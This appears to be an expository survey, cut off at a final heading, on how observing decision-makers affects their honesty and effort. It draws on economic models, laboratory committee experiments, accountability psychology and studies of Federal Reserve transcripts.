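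Observing only whether officials choose to reform is the worst arrangement. They all launch a reform to look aligned, but most then put no work into it. Liu compares this to "face innovation" in China, where local officials start reforms mainly to appear progressive.

If the principal also sees the result, she can reward success. Aligned officials work harder because they want the reform for its own sake, so success raises her belief that the official is aligned from 0.70 to 0.77, and failure lowers it to 0.44. She therefore wants to keep those who succeed and replace those who fail, and the officials know it. In this equilibrium she also has to replace officials who rightly kept the status quo, because biased officials would otherwise keep it even when the reform was good.

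Once she sees the effort too, the result stops mattering for the official's career. She would infer from an effort of 0.875 that he was aligned and would want to keep him even if the reform failed, so she can no longer credibly threaten to dismiss him for failing. Officials have to meet a standard of observed effort instead. In the third row of the table, this standard is just high enough to deter a biased official, who would lose 4 in effort and 1 from the reform itself to keep an office worth 5.

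Whether full observation helps her depends on the mix of officials. With these numbers, her payoff from policy is higher in the third row than in the second only if more than half of officials are aligned, because biased officials stop contributing when she sees their effort. She could also end up in the fourth row, where everyone makes the same visible effort and half the time it goes into a reform that is bound to fail.

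In 1995, Crémer made a related argument about renegotiation. If a principal threatens to punish poor results but can easily find out afterward that an able agent was unlucky, she will want to forgive him. An agent who expects forgiveness has less reason to work. Keeping her distance, so that she can't easily learn why results were poor, makes her threat believable.

Fox and Van Weelden also found cases in which the principal should not see everything, in a model where the expert wants to appear competent. When one state of the world is much likelier than the other, the principal should see either the action or its consequences, but not both. Full observation can be best in Liu's model because of the effort involved in implementation, but Fox and Van Weelden's expert does not have to implement anything.

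### When the evaluator has an opinion of her own

In the models so far, the evaluator learns about the agent from his choices and their consequences. Sometimes she never learns the truth and can only compare his advice with what she already thinks. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) modeled a firm that pays workers according to a supervisor's subjective evaluation.

The economist Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in *Why Yes Men*. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, such as the best value for a design parameter, and wants an employee to work hard on a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true value, she can reward him only for how close his estimate is to hers. This encourages effort, because a careful estimate tends to be closer to hers than a careless one, but it also encourages him to find out what she thinks.

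Suppose that her estimate and his each have an error variance of 1, and that he can guess her estimate, again with an error variance of 1. The errors are independent, and neither of them has any other information. To come as close as possible to her estimate, he reports

⅓ × (his own estimate) + ⅔ × (his guess at hers)

She can allow for this and subtract her own estimate, but the error in his guess remains. Her error variance would be 1 without him and 1/2 if he told her his own estimate. With what he actually tells her, it is 5/6, so two-thirds of the value of his work is lost. The better he can guess her opinion, the less she learns from him, and if he knows it exactly, he repeats it.

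In this setting, the boss loses information because she pays the worker for agreeing with her, which she does to get him to work. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that the firm need not choose, because a suitably designed contract can get the worker both to exert effort and to report truthfully. The distortion then comes from the contracts that firms use, and a firm that could write the better one would avoid it.

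Hanson also objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until the last moment, but real bosses with yes men usually make theirs clear. He suggests that these bosses may be showing dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who would think less of them if their subordinates disagreed.

Competition, as well as pay for agreement, can create yes men. Nyman and Cummins (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, found that competition between employees can make their investment decisions lean too far towards preconceived opinions. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, consider an agent who may lean the other way. Only he knows how accurate his information is. He has some reason to follow an instruction, since it contains information, but he may defy it to seem capable.

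A similar problem arises when the evaluator can check only part of the agent's evidence. Doctors rely on both test results and their own examinations, but a court can verify only the test results. In *The wrong kind of information*, Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2023) show that a well-meaning doctor may give too much weight to the test results. If he follows his own examination and the treatment fails, the court may wrongly conclude that he was reckless or acted for his own benefit.

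### When only one choice can visibly fail

Prat's manager stays honest partly because a bad decision may be exposed. This deterrent works unevenly if no one can ever judge the result of one of the options. *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) describes an expert who recommends either a risky action, which can visibly fail, or a safe one, whose outcome reveals little.

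Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, work out how sure of success such an expert must be before he recommends the risk. Let g be what his reputation gains from a success, l what it loses from a failure, and b a bonus that he receives only for a success. He recommends the risky action if its chance of success is at least

l / (g + b + l)

A junior expert might gain as much reputation from a success as he would lose from a failure, so without a bonus he needs a 50 per cent chance of success to propose a risk. A famous expert has less to gain and more to lose. If a failure would cost him three times the reputation a success would add, he needs a 75 per cent chance. A bonus for success worth twice that reputational gain would bring the threshold back to 50 per cent. The model predicts that senior experts propose fewer risks and succeed more often when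 they do. This holds only if the loss from failure grows relative to the gain from success as reputation rises, and the paper includes counterexamples.

Hiding the advice would change nothing in this version of the model. The adviser's reputation changes only when someone follows risky advice and the result appears, and that result reveals what the advice was. The caution comes from seeing outcomes only for the risky option.

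In the 2025 version, a committee that blocks some risky proposals has no effect on the expert's threshold, because a veto doesn't change his reputation. In the revised version, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026) find that a stricter committee makes him more cautious. Their new formula, however, gives him no reputational payoff at all when the committee blocks his proposal. The earlier assumption seems more natural, so the finding that gatekeeping discourages bold advice needs better support.

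### When several experts decide together

A committee's members can influence how the public judges each of them. In *On Committees of Experts* (2007), Visser and Swank study members who want to look well informed and share their information before voting on a project.

An example shows why such members avoid open disagreement. A committee has two members, each equally likely to be able or not. An able member always knows whether the project is good, and the other kind guesses. Two able members never disagree, so agreement raises the public's opinion of both. The public believes that each is able with probability 3/5 if it hears them agree, and 1/3 if it hears them disagree. Both therefore prefer to agree in public, whatever they said in private.

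Concern for reputation also affects what the committee decides. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, but a bad one does enough damage that the committee should approve only if both members are in favour. If the public sees only the decision, an approval implies that the members agreed, and the public's belief about each is 3/5. A rejection may mean that they disagreed, and the belief falls to 5/11, or about 45 per cent. The committee therefore has a reason to approve projects it should reject. In Visser and Swank's model, concern for reputation likewise makes the unconventional decision more attractive.

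In *Decision Making in Committees* (2007), Levy asks whether the public should see individual votes. When votes are secret, members lean toward the outcome that the voting rule already favors. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, members vote against it more often in secret than in public, so a committee that votes in public accepts more reforms. Levy also finds that secret voting can produce better decisions than public voting if the committee uses the right rule.

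The effect of transparency also depends on which part of the process is public. A member who changes his mind after a discussion in effect admits that his first opinion was weak. He can learn from his colleagues without embarrassment if outsiders see only the vote, but if they can also see the discussion, he may vote for a position he no longer believes.

### Conditions under which seeing the action helps or harms

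The table compares seeing the agent's action with not seeing it, leaving everything else the principal observes unchanged.

| Situation | Effect of seeing the action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The principal sees results, and neither choice is much better evidence of ability than the other | Helps | The agent stays honest and she learns more about him (Prat) |
| She sees results, and one choice is much better evidence of ability | Harms | The agent ignores his private signal (Prat) |
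| She doubts his motives, and he cares more about the decision than about his job | Helps | She can replace some biased agents (Maskin and Tirole) |
| She doubts his motives, he cares more about his job, and results come too late | Harms | Aligned and biased agents both pander (Maskin and Tirole) |
| The same, but results sometimes arrive in time | Can help | Biased agents sometimes make the right choice because it is popular (Maskin and Tirole) |
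| The same, but results usually arrive in time | Makes no difference to the decision | Fear of exposure already makes agents choose correctly (Maskin and Tirole) |
| The agent can make the safe-looking choice without research | Harms | He has less reason to investigate (Liu) |
| She already sees the choice and the result, and could also see the effort | Helps or harms | Aligned agents may work harder, but all agents may instead put on the same show of effort (Liu) |
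| One state is much likelier, and she already benefits from seeing results | Harms | She does better seeing the results alone (Fox and Van Weelden) |
| Only risky advice produces a visible result | Makes no difference | The result already reveals the advice (Lukyanov and Vlasova) |
| A committee votes on a reform | Helps or harms | The effect depends on the voting rule (Levy) |

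## Laboratory experiments with people

Researchers who study a real committee can read its votes, but they can't tell what each member privately believed or how good each member's judgement was. In a laboratory, they can assign both. They can also randomly assign how much the evaluator sees, whereas real committees often choose their own rules. However, the careers in these experiments are imaginary. The subjects are mostly students, a computer decides which of them are able, and a good reputation earns them a few francs or euros.

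### Committees under observation

Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested three levels of transparency on committees whose members want to appear competent. The details below come from a prepublication version (Fehrler and Hughes 2016). They recruited 132 students in Zurich, who played 20 rounds in changing groups of three, each with two voters and an observer.

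In each round, a coin toss selects a blue or a red jar, and two voters must say which. The committee chooses red only if both vote for it, so blue is the status quo. A quarter of voters are able and learn the jar's colour. The others see one ball from the jar, and since 11 of its 20 balls match its colour, their signal is right 55 per cent of the time. Voters know their own ability. They simultaneously announce a colour in a straw poll, chat for 90 seconds, and then vote. Afterwards an observer learns the true colour and estimates how likely each voter is to be able. Each voter's pay is proportional to that estimate and depends on nothing else.

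The observer always sees the committee's decision and whether it was right. The treatments differ in what else she sees:

| What else the observer sees | Errors when blue is right | Errors when red is right | All errors | All errors, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (secrecy) | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| Each member's vote (published votes) | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| The votes, the straw poll and the chat (full transparency) | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

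When committees should have changed the status quo, transparent ones failed to do so about twice as often as secret ones. Transparent committees also wrongly abandoned the status quo less often. Both differences are statistically significant. The overall gap of six points is less certain, because the standard errors on the two rates are 3.1 and 3.5 points.

Some of that gap may also reflect luck in which signals members received. An earlier version, Fehrler and Hughes (2015), calculates how often each set of committees would have erred if all members had shared everything they knew. Compared with that benchmark, the actual error rate was 1 percentage point higher for secret committees, 6 points higher for committees with published votes, and 9 points higher for fully transparent committees.

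### Why weak members stuck to their opinions

Suppose a weak voter draws a blue ball and says so, and his colleague then says red. The colleague may be able, so red is now more likely to be right, with a probability of about 62 per cent if everyone is honest in the straw poll. But able voters never have a reason to change their minds, so if he switches to red, the observer can conclude that he is weak and rate his chance of being able at zero. If he votes blue and blue turns out to be right, she rates it at 38 per cent. His expected rating is therefore about 14 per cent if he votes blue, which he thinks is probably wrong, and zero if he votes red.

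In Prat's example, the harm from watching disappeared when managers knew their own ability, but in this model self-knowledge causes the harm. Only someone who knows he is weak has a reason to change his mind. Fehrler and Hughes point out that members who didn't know their ability would have no reason to stick to their first opinion.

The students felt this pressure, but many resisted it. When a colleague reported the other colour and claimed to be able, weak voters changed their vote every time under secrecy and more than 90 per cent of the time when votes were published. Under full transparency they did so 47 per cent of the time, though the theory predicts they never would. The effect was clearest in committees where an able member knew the jar was red and a weak one had drawn blue. These committees never erred under secrecy but erred 45 per cent of the time under full transparency.

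Weak voters gained little by refusing to switch. Observers marked them down for switching but gave them credit for being right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the 2016 version, switching to agree with a colleague who claimed to be able lowered a weak voter's rating by 4.3 percentage points on average. In the 2015 version, it raised the rating by 6.2 points. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. Yet a colleague who made that claim was right almost three times in four, so about half of the weak voters kept an answer that was probably wrong, to avoid a penalty that hardly existed. An evaluator who wants people to change their minds in front of her must first convince them that she won't hold it against them.

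### When only the votes are public

Committees with published votes did about as badly as fully transparent ones, although the theory predicted that they would do as well as secret ones because their members could still talk in private. They did badly because able members lied about their colour in 19 per cent of straw polls and stayed silent in another 5 per cent. Observers who could see individual votes judged each voter by his own vote and ignored whether the committee was right. An able voter therefore lost nothing by misleading his colleague, and if the colleague then voted wrongly, the able voter looked better by comparison.

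Private discussion is therefore not enough to make people share what they know. Under secrecy, both members received the same credit or blame, so they had a common interest in being right.

### More honesty than the theory predicts

Under full transparency, the theory predicts that claims about ability will be uninformative, because every weak voter will claim to be able. About half of the students said something about their ability, and four in five of those claimed to be able. Just over half of these claims were lies, compared with the three-quarters expected if the claims had been uninformative. Almost all of the students who said they were weak were telling the truth.

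This honesty cost them money. Evaluators rated voters who claimed to be able 15 points higher than voters who said nothing, and rated voters who admitted to being weak about 17 points lower. The students seem to have learned from this, as the share who admitted weakness fell from 12.9 per cent in the first ten rounds to 6.8 per cent in the last ten, while silence became more common. People who deal with the same evaluators for years might become even less candid, although the experiment is too short to show this.

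The observers also overestimated the voters. On average, they put the chance that a voter was able at about 36 to 42 per cent, although only 25 per cent of voters were, and they gave some credit to voters who had plainly been wrong. But they adjusted their estimates in the right direction for every kind of information they saw.

### A principal who fears changing the status quo

At the error rates in the table, full transparency is better for a principal if a wrong change harms her more than about twice as much as a missed one. This was true of the observers in the experiment, who earned three points when the committee correctly kept blue and only one when it correctly chose red. Transparent committees made fewer wrong changes to red, and the observers earned slightly more from committee decisions under transparency, but the difference in earnings was not significant.

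If such a principal knew everything the members knew, then with these stakes she would change to red only if an able member supported it. She would never abandon blue wrongly, but she would miss red 56 per cent of the time. In theory, transparent committees miss red equally often, and they abandon blue wrongly 11 per cent of the time. They come close to what she wants only because members who don't listen to each other seldom agree on a change. If the rule required two votes to keep blue, their failure to listen would hurt her.

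### Committees that give an account afterwards

In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) had 282 subjects play a version of Visser and Swank's model, in which approving a project makes committee members look competent because it suggests that they agreed. The experimenters kept the discussion private and varied whether members could make a statement after the vote.

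A committee of two decides whether to approve a project that will either earn each member 110 points or lose him 120. If they reject it, they get nothing. Each member is able with probability 2/3 but doesn't know whether he is. Each gets a signal about the project, which is always right if he is able and uninformative if he isn't. Approval requires both votes. If the signals conflict, approving the project loses each member 5 points on average but still improves their reputation with the evaluators, who never learn whether the project was good.

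In half of the treatments, each member also earned up to 100 points depending on the evaluators' opinion of them. In theory, these committees would approve about a third of the projects on which their signals conflicted, and committees without this reputational incentive would approve none. In the laboratory, both kinds of committee approved such projects about equally often.

This is weak evidence that reputation does no harm. Committees without reputational concerns often discussed the gamble, since rejecting the project meant giving up any chance of a gain, and subjects who described themselves as tolerant of risk were more likely to approve. Their approvals hid any effect reputation had on the others. The reward for looking able was also small compared with the gamble. When evaluators saw only the decision, approval raised their estimate of a member by about 10 points, so a committee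 that cared about reputation should have approved every time, but it would have had to notice a net gain of 5 points in a bet whose outcome could vary by 230 points.

The clearer result concerns what the evaluators learned. In two treatments, each member could tell them how confident he was in the decision, on a scale from "very doubtful" to "very confident". Renes and Visser measured the information about ability in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. The table gives thousandths of a bit:

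| Members care about reputation | Evaluators see | In the members' two signals | In what evaluators saw | In evaluators' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Decision only | 71 | 5 | 1 |
| Yes | Decision and statements | 94 | 54 | 5 |
| No | Decision only | 89 | 4 | 0.1 |
| No | Decision and statements | 94 | 91 | 23 |

Members who cared about their reputation exaggerated. Evaluators saw them say "very confident" 71 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the other members. Even so, evaluators could learn far more from their statements than from the decision alone. Evaluators gave less weight to "very confident" when they knew that a member stood to gain from saying it, but they still used only a small part of the available information.

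The statements had no clear effect on the decisions. In a 2018 draft, Renes and Visser reported that letting members make statements led to considerably fewer bad approvals, because members could impress evaluators with words instead. This effect does not appear in the published version, which adds a fourth treatment.

Openness did less damage in Renes and Visser's experiment than in Fehrler and Hughes' Zurich experiment, perhaps because of when the evaluator saw what members said. Fehrler and Hughes' observers watched the discussion, so members had to worry about how each remark would look. Renes and Visser's committees talked in private, and members misreported their signals to each other in less than 1 per cent of cases. A statement made after the vote can mislead the evaluator, but it comes too late to stop members from sharing what they know.

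### Biased members and single forecasters

Observation can also restrain people who are biased towards the wrong decision. In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023) found that public voting leads to better decisions when members are strongly biased, and secret voting when they are not. In their experiment, described in an earlier version of the paper (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022), 216 students in Bologna voted in committees of three. Half of the members knew the right answer and half knew nothing. Each member also favoured one answer, and anyone could abstain.

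With a strong bias, committees were right 78 per cent of the time in public and 66 per cent in secret. Informed members whose favourite was wrong voted against it 79 per cent of the time in public, but only 41 per cent in secret. With a weak bias, public and secret committees did about equally well over the whole experiment, but in the last five rounds the secret ones were right 89 per cent of the time and the public ones 77 per cent. This was because half of the uninformed members abstained in secret and left the decision to those who knew, while only about a fifth did so in public.

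No one watched these voters. A correct vote earned a fixed bonus of 9 points in the "public" treatments and 1 point in the "secret" ones. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when a correct vote earns a larger bonus in public, but it assumes that public voting creates such a reward. As Fehrler and Hughes found, human observers may reward people differently from what a theory assumes.

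Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, studied individual forecasters. In each round, a computer draws a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden core. The forecaster sees the shell and has to predict the core's colour. Half of the time the shell matches the core, and half of the time its colour is random. The forecaster doesn't know which, and earns more if the evaluator thinks the shell was informative. The forecaster may report an orange shell as blue, but not the reverse. The evaluator always sees both the forecast and the core's actual colour. The experiment varied how strongly the known odds favoured one core colour.

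If 60 per cent of cores are blue, a forecaster who sees an orange shell should put the chance of an orange core at two-thirds, so an honest report will probably prove right. If 80 per cent are blue, the core is still more likely to be blue, at 57 per cent, and the forecaster does better to say blue. The 94 participants chose to report honestly 49 per cent of the time in the first case and 37 per cent in the second. Honesty was less common in the second case, as the theory predicts, but participants chose to hide an orange shell half of the time in the first case, where honesty was the slightly better strategy. Regardless of the odds, about two-fifths of forecasters mostly misreported and just under a third were mostly honest.

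The evaluators didn't work out what the forecasters were doing. A blue forecast is weaker evidence of ability when forecasters often fake blue forecasts, so evaluators should have given its accuracy less weight when 80 per cent of cores were blue. Instead, the gap between their ratings for right and wrong blue forecasts grew from 19 points to 26. Forecasters learned to report honestly when computerised evaluators took every report at face value and the odds were 60 to 40.

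In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Nunnari advises evaluators to judge experts by their eventual accuracy rather than by the advice itself. This removes any reward for merely sounding conventional. But when the odds favour blue 80 to 20, a forecaster who can name only one colour and wants to be right will still say blue after seeing orange. Rewarding accuracy would encourage him to reveal what he saw only if he could state a probability.

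Renes and Visser review two other experiments that help explain why the voters in Zurich were stubborn. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) found that people stick to a mistaken course of action more because of their reputation than because they value consistency. Falk and Zimmermann (2017) found that being consistent improves people's reputations but can make their decisions worse.

### Answering for the process or for the result

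Psychologists have studied how people think when they expect to explain themselves. Under process accountability, people expect to justify how they reached a judgement, whatever comes of it, while under outcome accountability they expect to be judged by whether they were right. Many of these experiments favour process accountability, which seems to contradict the economists' warnings about watching what an expert does.

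In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people made better probability judgements in some respects when they expected to explain their procedure. Accountability for outcomes didn't help in this way and could make their judgements noisier. Having to explain a procedure gives people a reason to look at all the evidence and treat similar cases alike, while knowing only that their accuracy will be scored gives them a reason to try harder but no guidance on how.

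De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, showed that this advantage depends on the task. In three studies, people learned to predict a quantity from several cues. Process accountability improved predictions when each cue added or subtracted a fixed amount, as when a used car loses a certain value per year of age and another per thousand miles. It did not help when the cues interacted, as when the effect of one drug depends on whether the patient is taking another. People can explain how they weigh separate cues, and having to explain this makes them weigh the cues more carefully. When cues interact, people do better by comparing a new case with cases they remember, and process accountability didn't improve that kind of judgement.

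In the largest of these studies, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov, Patil and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for a ten-month tournament. Holding forecasters accountable for either their accuracy (outcome accountability) or their reasoning (process accountability) made them more accurate than no accountability. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more, and its advantage grew over time, but forecasters under process accountability were better at sharing knowledge that helped others forecast. A mixture of the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

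In a long tournament, people have time to discover which methods work, including methods that are not in any guideline. They can learn much less from their results in a single laboratory session, which may be one reason process accountability looks better in laboratory experiments.

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, come closest to the economists' concern. They studied people who could follow a best-practice guideline or depart from it. Process accountability encouraged people to follow the guideline even when it was wrong, and outcome accountability encouraged them to depart from it even when it was right. So which kind of accountability is safer depends on how good the guideline is and how often people know something it leaves out.

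### Whether the psychology experiments test conformity

The economic model of conformity assumes an agent with a private signal and an evaluator who expects able people to act in a certain way. Most of the psychology experiments lack at least one of these conditions. In a typical prediction task, the experimenter supplies all the cues, so nobody has private information to suppress. The subjects also don't know what answer their questioner wants to hear.

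In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. When they do know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them, much like the yes men in Prendergast's model. The psychological and economic findings are therefore compatible, because having to explain a judgement can improve it when the audience has no obvious preference and distort it when it has one.

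Forecasters in the tournament gathered their own information, and everyone in the guideline study knew which choice was approved, so each study meets a different one of the missing conditions. Neither was designed to test whether people hide information to make an evaluator think they are capable. The psychologists also mostly compare judging the process with judging the outcome, but in Prat's model the evaluator always sees the outcome, and the question is whether she should also see the action.

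None of the experiments described here makes exactly that comparison for a single decision-maker who is unsure of his own ability. Meloso and colleagues come closest, because their forecasters didn't know whether their signals were any good, but their evaluators always saw both the forecast and the result.

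## Field studies of central banks, legislatures, funds and factories

Outside the laboratory, people's careers depend on what others think of them, but researchers have to wait for something to change what observers can see. They can then compare behaviour before and after the change, or compare the people it affected most with the rest. Usually nobody knows what the right decision was, so most field studies show how behaviour changed but not whether decisions got worse.

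Decision-makers worried about publicity long before economists modelled it. James Madison thought secrecy was critical to the success of the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. In 1974 the US Supreme Court, ruling on President Nixon's tapes, wrote that people who expect publicity may "temper candor with a concern for appearances". Prat noted that freedom-of-information laws often protect the advice officials receive before a decision, and his model offers a justification. But officials also have less admirable reasons to want secrecy, so their opinions are weak evidence.

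### A committee that learned it was on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, consists of seven governors, who work in Washington, and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks. All 19 speak at its meetings, but only twelve vote. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts with a five-year lag, and later extended the policy to new meetings.

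Greenspan had told Congress that the committee could not work well if members had to worry about half-formed ideas becoming public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Members did not choose this change, and researchers can read what they said when they thought no outsider would ever know. The Fed had always published their votes, but much of the disagreement did not show up in them. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 to record who spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate. In her corrected figures, voting members did so 11.8 per cent of the time and non-voting members 19.3 per cent, while only 7.5 per cent of official votes were dissents.

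*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses these records to compare meetings before and after the change. After 1993 members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan, even allowing for economic conditions and inflation forecasts. Official votes, which had been public all along, did not change. Members also became less likely to criticise a proposal in discussion and then vote for it. In a working-paper version, Meade and Stasavage (2004) found the same change in dissent over the committee's "bias", its stated leaning about future policy.

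The comparison has no control group, because every member came under observation at once. Greenspan's authority may also have grown over these years, which would have reduced open disagreement with or without transcripts. The number of dissenting votes did not change, which counts against this explanation, but dissents were so rare that a change would have been hard to detect.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, repeated the comparison with data from 1970 to 2008. Before the change, governors recommended a different rate from the chair's 29 per cent of the time. Afterwards the figure was about 10 percentage points lower, allowing for economic forecasts. The same regression implies a drop of only about 2 points for the bank presidents. (The paper puts it at 4 points, apparently by combining two regressions.)

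### How members' speech changed

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, measured much more of what members said. They used topic modelling, in which a computer finds themes in a text from the words that tend to occur together. Each topic k gives every word v a probability β_kv, and each statement d devotes a share θ_dk to topic k. The probability that a word in the statement is v is then

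Σ_k θ_dk · β_kv

The program estimates both sets of numbers from the transcripts without being given the topics. Hansen and colleagues used 40 topics, so a speech of any length is reduced to 40 shares, one for each topic. They then found the topics that best predicted dissent in Meade's records and used them to estimate how likely each speech was to contain no dissent.

They also separated two parts of each meeting. Members first described the state of the economy, using material they had gathered over several weeks. Greenspan then proposed a policy and the others responded. Extra preparation should show up mainly in the discussion of the economy, and conformity mainly in the discussion of policy.

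After 1993 the average member used 53 per cent more numbers when describing the economy. In the policy discussion, members spoke 30 per cent more words but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. This looks like the change Greenspan had predicted, with longer prepared speeches and less argument. But the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. Discussions of monetary policy may also have been growing more technical everywhere.

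To isolate the effect of reputation, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. In Holmström's model, a newcomer has more to gain from impressing people because they know less about him. The researchers followed the 19 members who were in office when the change came, from 1989 to 1997, and estimated

y_it = α_i + δ_t + η·E_it + φ·T_t·E_it + ε_it

y_it is a measure of member i's speech at meeting t, and E_it is his years of experience in the Federal Reserve. T_t is 1 after the change and 0 before it. The term α_i accounts for each member's usual style, and δ_t accounts for anything that affects everyone at a meeting, such as a recession. The coefficient φ measures how much the effect of the change depended on experience.

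The table shows how much more the change affected a member with 20 years' less experience than a colleague, as a percentage of the average before November 1993:

| Measure | Describing the economy | Discussing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on data | +24% | +6% (not significant) |
| Statements made | −6% (not significant) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (not significant) | −52% |
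| Similarity to colleagues' topics (three measures) | −1% to −7% | 0% to +6% (one measure significant) |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers thus brought more data and a wider range of topics to their prepared remarks. When the discussion turned to policy, they participated less and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

The evidence that they dissented less is fragile. The estimated effect is only about 3 percentage points and is no longer significant if the model has 70 topics instead of 40. Hansen and colleagues also ran their equation with Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent and found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

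The evidence for preparation also has a weakness. As a check, the researchers pretended that the change had come in October 1990 and found almost no significant effects. But their estimate for newcomers' use of numbers when describing the economy was 47.5 per cent, nearly the same as after the real change. That estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it makes the real one less convincing. The time newcomers spent on data is better evidence, because the estimated effect in this check was in the opposite direction to the one after the real change.

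### Weighing preparation against conformity

Preparation gives a committee more information, but conformity leads members to withhold some of it. To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues examined whose topics other members later took up. They measured how closely each member's topics in the discussion of the economy matched each colleague's topics in the discussion of policy. They then used these matches to calculate an influence score, in which a match with an influential colleague counts for more, as a link from an important page does in Google's PageRank. They calculated a similar score for influence from one meeting's policy discussion to the next.

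After 1993 newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, by 2 to 7 per cent within meetings and 1 to 6 per cent across meetings, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent. This matters because the chair's preferred change in policy has historically passed almost one for one into the committee's decision, according to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

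However, the influence score can't fully separate the two, because a newcomer who says what his colleagues were going to say anyway will also appear to influence them. This is less of a worry for the scores within meetings, because newcomers' prepared remarks had become less like their colleagues'. But the scores across meetings are based on the policy discussion, where newcomers may have begun to sound more like everyone else, and the same topics often come up again at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues say that greater influence for newcomers does not by itself show that US monetary policy improved.

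### Did the recommendations get better?

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate the effect on accuracy. In their model the economy is either in a boom, which calls for higher interest rates, or in a recession, which calls for lower ones. Each member receives a private signal and has a bias, π. If he doesn't care about his reputation, he recommends higher rates when he thinks the probability of a boom is above π. π is 1/2 for an unbiased member, lower for a "hawk", who worries more about inflation, and higher for a "dove", who worries more about recession. Members also want the public to think they are experts, who always know the state of the economy and recommend the right policy.

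Publishing individual recommendations gives hawks and doves a reason to hide their biases, and hiding them can make the recommendations more accurate. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that this benefit outweighs the distortions that earlier work emphasised. They find that publication makes recommendations more accurate in recessions, less accurate in booms and more accurate overall for a principal who minds both kinds of error equally. A principal who cares mainly about avoiding inflation might still prefer secrecy.

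On this reading, the drop in disagreement that Meade and Stasavage found could be an improvement. Bank presidents had tended to favour higher rates than governors, and the gap narrowed by about 0.06 percentage points after 1993. Mattozzi and Nakaguma likewise found in their voting experiment that public votes worked better when members were strongly biased.

But the bank presidents also began to respond more to conditions in their own regions. With publication, if unemployment in a president's region rises from 3 points below the national rate to 3.35 points above it, the interest rate he recommends moves from 0.14 percentage points above the committee's choice to 0.14 below. When members thought their discussions were private, regional unemployment had no significant effect. The committee sets one interest rate for the whole country, so a president trying to please a regional audience may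 give worse advice, and the model implies more errors when regional conditions differ more.

The accuracy estimates depend heavily on the model. Nobody can observe whether a given meeting called for higher or lower rates, so Iaryczower and colleagues infer it from economic forecasts and from the recommendations themselves. They assume that, given the state of the economy, members' recommendations are independent. But under Greenspan, members heard his proposal before they gave their own views. If some simply followed him, the method could count their agreement as shared knowledge and overstate their accuracy. More conformity after 1993 could then look like better judgement. The model also leaves out any extra preparation.

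### Arguments that may have moved elsewhere

Some disagreement may have moved from the meetings into private conversations. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain how he was leaning. A governor could object then and say little on the record. Governors share a building with the chair, so they could do this more easily than the bank presidents, and their recorded disagreement fell further. But private talks can't easily explain the difference between newcomers and veterans, because Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they left out all the governors except Greenspan.

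The Bank of England has tried to keep the benefits of both privacy and publicity. Its rate-setting committee came to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because members still have a reason to prepare and can think aloud in private. The arrangement resembles Renes and Visser's experiment, in which committee members talked privately and then made statements to their evaluators.

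### Delegates in Vietnam

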